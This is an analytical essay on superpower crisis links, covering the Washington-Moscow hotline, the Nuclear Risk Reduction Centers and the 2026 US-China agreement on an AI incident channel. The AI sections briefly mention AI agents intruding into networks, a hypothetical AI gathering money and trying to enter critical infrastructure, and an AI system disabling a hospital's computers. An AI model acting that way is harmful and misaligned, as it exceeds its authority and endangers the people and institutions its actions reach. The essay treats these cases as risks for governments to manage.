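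The best evidence that the hotline lowered risk comes from messages explaining military actions. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* in June 1967 arrived while the Soviets could still have misread the American flight. Nixon's explanation of the October 1973 alert was just as clear, but it came after the worst of the crisis had passed, so it can have done little to reduce the danger. It may have helped relations afterwards.

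Soviet pressure on Washington had mixed results. Brezhnev's appeal about the Third Army probably helped a little. It was specific and contained no threat, and Nixon could act on it by pressing Israel. Kosygin's warning of 10 June 1967 and Brezhnev's letter of 24 October 1973 also led the Americans to press Israel, but both times they made a military move as well. Threats of this kind raised the risk. Kosygin sent his over the hotline and Brezhnev sent his through the embassy, with no obvious difference in effect.

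The messages about Afghanistan and Poland put a position on record, which ordinary diplomatic notes could also have done. Carter is unlikely to have expected Brezhnev to withdraw an army that had just arrived in Afghanistan. Such a message might still prevent a later misjudgment by showing how seriously the sender takes an event, but there is no good evidence that these messages did.

The sample is small, and it contains more quarrels than quiet explanations, perhaps because memoir writers remember quarrels. An explanation that prevented a crisis would also leave less evidence for historians.

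### The silence of 1983

There is no record of the hotline being used in autumn 1983, which many historians consider the most dangerous period after 1962. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. In November NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise in which officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

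The airliner was over or near Soviet airspace for more than two hours, so in theory Moscow had time to ask Washington whether the plane was American. But the Soviet air-defense commanders in the Far East treated it as a military intruder and handled it themselves, and the Americans did not realize in time that it was in danger. By the time either leader could have sent a message, the passengers were dead and the governments were arguing about blame.

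Petrov had only minutes, and an exchange over the hotline took much longer, even when both sides hurried. The Americans had a similar false alarm on 9 November 1979, when exercise data on a live warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers in Colorado found the mistake within minutes by checking other sensors. Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later, after the story had reached the newspapers.

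Able Archer lasted for days, so there was time to use the hotline. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and the exercise included some of those signs. The Soviets readied nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland while it was under way. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the danger had been real and that Washington had not understood it at the time. Some historians, including Simon Miles, doubt that Soviet leaders ever believed an attack was coming. This dispute is about how close the two sides came to war, and it matters less for assessing the hotline, because on either view hardly anyone in Washington knew that there was something to explain.

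A direct link helps only if someone realizes that the other side might be frightened. Johnson's staff realized that the *Liberty* flight might frighten the Soviets, but NATO's planners regarded Able Archer as a routine yearly exercise and would have had no particular reason to send a hotline message about it.

The Soviets knew that they were alarmed and could have asked Washington about the exercise. But a question would have revealed what their intelligence services were watching and how nervous they were. The answer would also have been of little use to a government that already suspected a surprise attack, because Washington would have said it was only an exercise whether it was harmless or cover for an attack.

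Advance notice, which the hotline agreement did not require, avoids part of this problem. A government that has promised to announce every large exercise or missile launch does so whether or not it thinks anyone is worried, and the other side can compare the announcement with what it sees.

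## The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987

The hotline agreement did not require either side to send messages. A routine missile test can look like an attack on radar, but a president was unlikely to write to the Kremlin about one. Two agreements of the early 1970s already required the superpowers to announce certain missile launches, but neither government had an office for this work. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) complained that no institution in either country had "the dedicated responsibility" for finding ways to reduce nuclear risks.

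In 1988 the two governments opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. These permanently staffed offices exchange *notifications*, which are messages in an agreed form about defined events such as missile launches. The centers operate far below the level of the two countries' leaders.

### The crisis center that senators proposed

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson introduced an amendment that made the Defense Department study several ways to reduce the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including a "crisis control center". According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the Pentagon reported in April 1983 that a multinational center in a neutral country was infeasible and that it was too early to propose a Soviet-American one. It feared the Soviets would use a joint center to spy and spread false information.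 It also thought a center could add a "cumbersome, extra layer" to decisions just when speed mattered most. The Pentagon preferred better equipment, including the fax machines the hotline later received.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials and officers. Its members included Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy in 1973, and William Perry, a future defense secretary. *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford paper of the time, describes Perry's own version of the idea as two jointly staffed stations, one in each capital. The working group asked for a center in each capital, open day and night, that would host liaison officers from the other side as a first step toward joint staffing.

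The Senate committee dates the group's report to 23 November 1983, after that autumn's scares (the downing of the Korean airliner, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer). *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) instead places the report several months before the scares and calls it prescient for that reason. The senators' proposal did come before the scares, since they had started work in 1982.

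A Senate resolution of February 1984 listed five things the centers might do. Their staffs could plan for nuclear incidents caused by third parties, stay in close contact during such incidents, and share information about groups trying to acquire nuclear weapons. They could also explain military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis, and discuss nuclear doctrine and forces. The committee thought the staffs might even negotiate, so it wanted the American center to answer to the secretary of state.

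### Two national offices

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. At the first meeting, in May 1986, the Americans proposed various roles for the centers and the Soviets mostly listened, according to the CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986). The Soviets persuaded the Americans to add "nuclear" before "risk reduction centers". The formal negotiations took only three days, one in January 1987 and two in May, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September.

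The 1987 agreement has seven articles and two protocols. Each government runs and staffs its own center. They must use the centers for the launch notifications already required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements, and they can add other kinds of notification later. Either side may also send extra messages as a show of good will. According to a State Department commentary, the centers have no crisis-management role, and the hotline remains the channel for heads of government.

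| | Proposals of 1983–84 | Agreement of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | National crews with liaison officers, later mixed crews | National crews |
| Subjects | Nuclear terrorism, incidents caused by third parties, alarming military activities, doctrine | Missile launches, with other subjects by later agreement |
| Information | Mostly voluntary | Required notifications, plus optional messages |
| Role in a crisis | Close contact between the staffs | None intended |

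Fear of spying is the best-documented reason the plan shrank. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty Is Ready--but Centers on Risk Reduction Are Not* (1987) reports that the Pentagon expected Soviet espionage and that Kremlin officials thought they would lose secrets through the Moscow center. According to the newspaper's report on the signing, *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*, negotiators considered mixed U.S.-Soviet crews but dropped the idea because the centers would contain sensitive military communications equipment. Instead, each side agreed to admit designated liaison officers from the other's embassy.

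Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had narrowed the plan to limit Congress's influence over the talks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov dispute this, citing CIA reports that the Americans proposed broader roles for the centers, including notice of military exercises, while the Soviets insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. But the Pentagon had clearly disliked the broader plan since 1983, so both governments probably helped to narrow it.

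Some of the plan's supporters had narrowed it too. Barry Blechman had belonged to the working group, but by 1986 he and Michael Krepon were recommending separate national staffs that would begin by exchanging data. They also advised against using the centers to settle disputes. Blechman still seems to have found the result disappointing, since he titled a 1988 article about it "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk".

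Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, in December 1987, before the centers that would exchange its data existed. American agencies had argued for months over which of them would house the center in Washington. The treaty gave them a deadline, because the first notifications would be due within 30 days of its entry into force, as the White House's *National Security Decision Directive* (1988) noted. The directive put the American center in the State Department, and Moscow put its own in the Ministry of Defense. Both opened on 1 April 1988.

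### One missile launch, step by step

On 31 May 1988 the two governments extended the duty to announce launches through a new agreement. Each must notify the other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notification gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. Because the agreement covers every such launch, no official has to decide whether a particular test might frighten the other side.

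When Russia plans a test, its center sends the notification to Washington in Russian. Jonathan Winward, one of the watch officers who staff the Washington center around the clock, described the next steps in a State Department transcript. A communications officer receives the message and passes it to a watch officer, who translates it and prepares a cable for the rest of the government. After senior staff review the cable, the watch officer sends it to several State Department offices and to the National Military Command Center, the part of the Pentagon that housed the hotline's first American terminal.

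For an American launch, the responsible agency drafts the notification. According to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, watch officers proofread the text and check that it has the right format and complies with the treaty. Other staff review it again, and the center transmits it within a set period. American notifications are always in English, so the Russians translate them.

The centers' original equipment closely copied the hotline's, with fax machines, two satellite circuits and random keys on floppy disks, but their link was separate. They agreed to replace the fax with scanned files in the mid-1990s. According to TIME, the lines to Russia now run by satellite and undersea cable, and the American center has two back-up sites.

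A notification is useful only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Defense Ministry. Russia's warning system detected the rocket. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate his "nuclear briefcase".

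They think the Russian center would have delivered the notice correctly. This is plausible, since the center belongs to the ministry that was never told about the rocket. But someone would still have had to pass the message from the center to the warning crews, and nobody has explained why the Norwegian notice got lost.

### What the centers exchange

The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year, under the INF Treaty and the launch agreement. It later began handling multilateral agreements, and by 2023 it had more than 50 foreign partners. Jody Daniel, its director, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov annual figures for 2017 to 2022.

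| Agreement | Subject | 2017, received / sent | 2022, received / sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 1,035 / 1,172 | 891 / 1,182 |
| Vienna Document | Military confidence-building in Europe | 1,608 / 35 | 1,561 / 36 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | Conventional arms in Europe | 1,136 / 55 | 844 / 55 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 921 / 80 | None |
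| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | 56 / 76 | 77 / 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 0 / 46 | 66 / 114 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear tests | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Nuclear explosions for civilian purposes | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| INF Treaty | Medium-range missiles | 8 / 4 | None |

Including a few service messages, the total for 2022 was nearly 5,000. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, accounts for about two-fifths of it. The 1988 launch agreement isn't listed separately, so the director probably counted launch notices under New START, and the figures don't show how many there were.

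This traffic consists mostly of routine notices about weapons and units that are rarely doing anything alarming, and the number of messages doesn't measure how much danger they prevented. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede this but still think the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation. Rose Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge, since she was the chief American negotiator of New START and relied on the center as a State Department official. But the claim is reasonable for missile launches, because each side can check the notice against its own sensors.

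### A message on 11 September 2001

The clause on extra messages proved useful after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3 and wanted Moscow to know why, but a military communications link in the Pentagon was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, instead used the center to tell the Russians about the alert, adding, "This is not directed at Russia".

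Washington did not explain the same level of alert in October 1973, when Kissinger wanted to shock Moscow, but in 2001 it had good reason to reassure the Russians. The center gave Armitage a channel that was already staffed and working. The center can't have been Putin's only source of reassurance, since he was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day.

### Cyber incidents and the message of 31 October 2016

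In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for serious cyber incidents too. The best-known use for this purpose was on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. The White House later confirmed that it had "contacted the Russian government directly regarding malicious cyberactivity" aimed at state election systems.

Accounts differ on how the message travelled. According to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog, it went over the link between the risk reduction centers. Sputnik (2016), a Russian state outlet, relayed an NBC News report in which American officials said the Obama administration had used the "red phone" for the first time.

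The quoted part of the White House statement doesn't name the channel, and neither does Obama (2016), *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity*, which refers only to "repeated private and public warnings". The centers' link is still much more likely, because the two governments had opened it to cyber incidents three years earlier and the White House described a contact with the Russian government without mentioning a message between presidents. The officials who spoke to NBC may have meant the centers' link too, since "red phone" can't be literally right and American officials often use "hotline" loosely.

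In this message the Americans were complaining about what Russia was doing, whereas a launch notification explains what the sender is about to do. The message was closer to the hotline protests over Afghanistan and Poland, and there is no good evidence that it changed Russian behavior. Obama announced sanctions on 29 December, so he evidently did not think the warnings had been enough.

The American center handled only 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, including those under a separate arrangement in the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, a security body that includes both countries. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the European arrangement was first used in 2020, over the SolarWinds cyberattack. One likely reason for so few notifications is that officials have more to judge in a cyber incident than in a launch. They have to decide how serious it is, who did it,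 and whether to reveal that they know.

### After New START

The United States and Russia kept exchanging New START notifications through the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. They exchanged 2,073 in 2022, up from 1,704 the year before. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States kept sending notifications on its own until June, hoping to bring Russia back.

This removed most of the direct traffic between the two centers. Judging by the 2022 figures, the other agreements that only Washington and Moscow share produced a few dozen messages a year at most. The launch notices continued because they rest on the separate 1988 agreement, which both governments promised in 2023 to keep. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said both sides still gave at least 24 hours' notice, according to Reuters' *Russia, US warn each other about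 planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles* (2024). That month, Gamberini's *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (2024) listed launch notices and cyber incidents among the American center's work.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its notifications had stopped more than two and a half years earlier, so the expiry probably changed little in the daily traffic, but Russia can no longer resume the notifications under the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notifications and crisis communication. The two countries also agreed to announce major strategic exercises through the centers, and Ryabkov's recent remarks about existing arrangements suggest that this agreement still operates. The evidence is mostly official assurances, because the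 centers' messages are confidential and the published figures end in 2022.

The surviving notices cover the event most likely to cause a sudden alarm. But the two governments no longer receive the regular information about each other's forces that had helped them interpret movements they saw by satellite.

The American center is still in the State Department. The government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021 because much of its work no longer concerned nuclear weapons. In 2020 it belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Its current bureau is less clear. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8086, would write the center into law and have it report to the under secretary for arms control and international security.

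### Why the routine lasted

The centers test their line every two hours, with a person at each end, so the staff should discover a fault long before anyone urgently needs the link. Permanent crews also keep a translator on duty at all times. But the hotline has had crews and regular tests since 1963, so these were not what the centers added.

The larger change was that the two governments had agreed in advance what to report and how. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as effectively preauthorized, so watch officers can send them without asking a senior official to make a phone call. A duty to announce every launch covers even a test that seems as routine to officials as Able Archer did to NATO's planners.

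A fixed form also leaves less room for misunderstandings like those over "Comrade Kosygin" and the *Liberty* in 1967. A launch notification has a date and two locations, with no tone to interpret. The recipient doesn't have to do anything in return, so the governments can keep exchanging notices while they disagree about almost everything else.

These habits don't help against deliberate threats. The centers gave Washington no way to deal with Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine, which they weren't designed to do. Such habits also work only between governments that have accepted the duty to notify. China and Russia exchange launch notices through the Russian center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024). Washington and Beijing have discussed a similar arrangement but haven't agreed on one. When China tested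 a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026, it reportedly gave the United States little advance notice.

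## The AI incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although they have not agreed to announce missile launches to each other. Through an *AI incident channel*, one government warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. The event might begin in a military unit or, as in this year's best-known cases, at a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models. American officials now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because President Trump prefers the term.

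As of 24 November 2026 there was no public sign that the channel was operating. Both governments had agreed that it should exist, but neither had published any rules for using it.

### Proposals for armies

The early proposals concerned military AI. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued for confidence-building measures because every country has an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. Governments could, for example, notify each other about their AI-enabled systems.

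They worried partly that if machines fight faster than people can follow, a small mistake could spread before anyone steps in. They also worried that a machine would follow its programming even when the result was absurd, whereas a human crew can use judgment to follow a loose order, such as to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. In 1962 the officers of B-59 could at least consider the consequences of firing a nuclear torpedo. This view of machines is now dated because current AI systems can work from loosely worded instructions, but they can still act on them in ways their owners did not want.

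Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile. This complicates any notification scheme, because an "AI incident" could be almost anything, whereas a missile launch has a time and a place. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* raised the same difficulty about talks between the two governments, in which "AI" had covered self-driving cars, face-swapping apps and a possible robot apocalypse.

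The National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement to reduce the risk of maritime crises. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry with Washington.

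### Companies enter the proposals

By 2023, staff at the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the people proposing these measures. They helped write *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which reports the results of a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Crisis hotlines and incident sharing come first on its list of measures, ahead of published model descriptions, watermarks and joint exercises.

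Shoker and colleagues favored confidence-building measures because governments can start small and change them easily. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a treaty with fixed definitions could soon be out of date. They also thought rivals could share safety research without sharing performance research, because the two are largely separate. That separation may not hold for incident reports, since a government that explains how an AI system broke into a hospital's network also reveals something about what the system can do.

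They noted that most AI developers are not governments, so either companies or states might have to carry out the measures. The question of who would do so had never come up with a hotline between two heads of government.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline between Washington and Beijing that would cover both military and civilian AI systems. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already had. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, had earlier published *Call me, maybe?* (2023), a study of hotlines and global catastrophic risk.

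Ruhl gave two examples of how the United States and China might use the channel. In the first, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell China that the system's behavior is unintended. In the second, China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two countries might then have only minutes to act together.

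The first example closely resembles Johnson's message about the *Liberty*. The second is harder, since even Johnson's first reply to Kosygin in 1967 took almost an hour.

Ruhl also borrowed from the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, under which the superpowers promised to report nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. He proposed an AI equivalent that could include notice of new military AI systems and of major training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Neither government has publicly taken up this idea. Each side can check a launch notice against its own radar, but can't easily see what a computer in a foreign data center is calculating. Notice of a training run would also reveal the sender's progress to a competitor.

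He warned that setting up a line would not be enough, because China had ignored crisis lines before, including after its balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

### Two years without official talks

The governments had begun to discuss the matter before Ruhl wrote. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about a "red phone for AI" at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended recalled that the Americans arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic. The four are anonymous, and their recollections apparently reflect one side's disappointment.

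The United States and China held no further official AI talks for more than two years. Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, called the gap remarkable given how quickly the technology was developing. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments.

Chinese thinking had apparently changed by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Carnegie concluded that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". The tests suggest that the two sides could now compare technical findings, which would have been difficult in Geneva, but one institute's tests don't establish what Chinese officials think.

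### What the dialogue was supposed to do first

Most of the published advice for the new dialogue recommended starting small. Carnegie wanted the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposed a working group that would start with easy exchanges of information and move on to technical cooperation. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries share AI research and find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

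Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offered a more complete design in September 2026. They proposed a standing body with four jobs:

- agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- review incidents together afterwards

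A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives, and the two countries would introduce the scheme in phases. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren drew on earlier talks between the two countries' armed forces about safety at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

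The order of the four jobs is sensible, since officials can't easily report an incident until they know what counts as one. The two governments instead announced the channel first and left the definitions for later. The hotline's founders also declined to define an emergency in 1963, but they were connecting two leaders who could each decide when to write. Watch officers who must send routine notices need clearer instructions.

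Some American commentators feared that the talks would go too far. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supported crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, but warned against a drift toward enforceable limits. It pointed out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons had also begun with talks. Like the hotline, an incident channel restricts nothing by itself, which probably helps explain why an administration that dislikes AI regulation was willing to propose one.

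### From a bank's offices to the White House

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The American side proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Bessent compared it to other cross-border activity and said greater transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the channel as Bessent's main concern in the talks on the weekend of 19 and 20 September.

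The outcome of the summit was unclear at first. On Friday 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the incident channel. China's State Council published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both documents.

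The two texts match closely on the channel, with small differences elsewhere. The Americans wrote that the countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese wrote the same about "AI incidents". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence (SI), but the Chinese text kept the name AI. The White House expected the next round of talks "by November 2026", and the Chinese expected it "in November 2026".

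These differences do no harm yet. It matters more that neither government gave a date for opening the channel or described how it would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, which they listed separately, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

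### The November meetings

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but did not explain what made an incident serious. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But he warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

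Six days later the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centers abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

The Chinese accounts of the meeting were general. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout contained pledges of greater AI cooperation but no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its own account.

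In September both governments had written that they agreed to establish the channel. After the meeting, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. The newspaper may have been cautious, or officials may have become less committed once they began to discuss details.

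Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff (2026) reported the closest Chinese wording, Xi's call to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Even if both leaders agreed to it, it would not give the two countries a procedure for reporting a failure.

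In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). But the most prominent intrusions of the year had come from OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). Bessent, the channel's main American sponsor, was therefore already inclined to blame China for AI incidents. If his colleagues think the same way, they may use the channel mostly for protests, as Washington used the risk reduction centers in October 2016.

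### How long a channel takes to open

No channel is operating two months after the announcement, which is not surprising. The hotline opened 71 days after the June 1963 agreement was signed, and the risk reduction centers opened six and a half months after theirs. Those agreements, however, had already settled most of the details.

The September 2026 announcement resembles Moscow's acceptance of the idea of a link on 5 April 1963, when negotiators had not yet worked out the details. The hotline opened 147 days later. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in mid-February 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials an occasion to produce a text.

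### What an operating channel would need

The table compares the rules an incident channel needs with what the two governments have published. "Proposed" means an outside expert has suggested a rule, and "absent" means neither government has published one and none of these experts has offered one in detail.

| Requirement | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and subject | Settled | The United States and China, for AI incidents |
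| Triggers and threshold | Proposed | Unauthorized access by an AI agent (Triolo); serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
| Duty to send a notice | Absent | The governments agreed to a channel, with no stated duty to use it |
| Named offices | Proposed | Existing AI safety institutions or new regulators (Triolo) |
| Staffing | Proposed | Dedicated technical staff (Triolo) |
| Route to the leaders | Proposed | Quick, if nuclear command or similar systems are affected (Sisson) |
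| Form of the notice | Absent | Godek and Elmgren propose procedures, but no government has published a form |
| Reply times | Absent | Nothing |
| Secrecy rules | Absent | Triolo calls the protection of sensitive information essential to the channel's survival |
| Equipment and tests | Absent | Nothing |

Officials may have settled more of this in private, since governments often keep such arrangements confidential. But a secret definition of "incident" would not much help the companies that have to recognize incidents.

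Like the hotline, the AI channel has no set reply time. In 1967 both leaders answered quickly because they were frightened, but officials handling mostly technical notices on an AI channel will not always feel that pressure. If each side had to acknowledge messages within a short time, even without answering them, the sender would at least know that someone competent had read them.

The hotline used one-time tape to protect messages from eavesdroppers. A government reporting an AI incident may be just as worried about the recipient, who could learn about a weakness in the sender's best models or copy the method of a break-in. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides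 protected sensitive information.

### Which incidents to report

Triolo thinks the likely trigger for a notice is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Triolo's trigger would give early warning, but perhaps so many notices that officials might stop reading them carefully. If the governments waited for the kind of damage Chan describes, they would send few notices, but the damage would already have begun.

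A workable rule might combine the two, with routine notices for intrusions and urgent ones for harm. Triolo pointed out that the governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home and then agree on when to tell each other.

Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents by cause. Her first category covers accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research, and her second covers deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction fits the hotline's history. A government reporting an accident explains something about its own side, as Johnson did over the *Liberty*. A government reporting an attack is likely to be asking for help or making an accusation, and accusations over the hotline had little success. However, the victim often can't tell at first which kind of incident it is.

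The best argument for the channel is that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, in an article that The Straits Times quotes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He called the hotline "a step in the right direction".

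He is right that such an assurance would be valuable, but a government that had really attacked would send the same one. In 1967 Soviet ships could watch the American carriers, so Moscow had some means of checking Johnson's claims. The sender of an AI notice would have to include details the recipient could check, such as the addresses the agents had used, the systems they had entered and when their operators had shut them down. Such a notice would help the victim even if it distrusted the sender's motives.

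Other cases don't fit either of Sisson's categories. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. An officer who believes a false report thinks he has learned something alarming about China and doesn't know he is dealing with an AI incident. An ordinary crisis line between the governments would be more useful to him than a channel for AI incidents.

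Stephen Wu, an investor, told the AFP news agency that the word "incident" might also cover a stolen model or a market crash. He asked who would be at each end of the channel. The answer depends on what counts as an incident, because a central banker would be the wrong person to receive a report about a stolen model.

### A limited relationship and a habit of talking

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may already have come close to the limit of what the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reason to be wary of cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely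 for the foreseeable future".

McGuire's judgment is plausible, and the new chip rules in November support it. His view is less discouraging for an incident channel than for most other forms of cooperation. Washington and Moscow could agree on the hotline in 1963 partly because it required little of them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the two sides to begin with what he calls "the low-hanging fruit", a conversation about how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

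War on the Rocks identifies two weaknesses of such modest measures. They are voluntary and unenforceable, so either side can easily abandon them. Negotiators can also come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of any practical benefit. An example would be if the two countries held a dialogue at every summit without building the channel.

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. The history of older crisis links mostly supports this. In 2001 Richard Armitage could reassure Moscow through a center whose staff exchanged messages every day. But regular contact between operators isn't enough. By June 1967 the hotline's crews had tested their machines for almost four years, and the Americans still had to ask how to address the Soviet premier.

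The habit now exists mainly between the two presidents, who met three times between May and November. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would judge the summits by whether they produce working arrangements that keep presidents from having to step into every dispute. The two governments could start the incident channel with test messages. These would require a line and a named office at each end, but no agreement on what an incident is and no disclosure about anyone's models.

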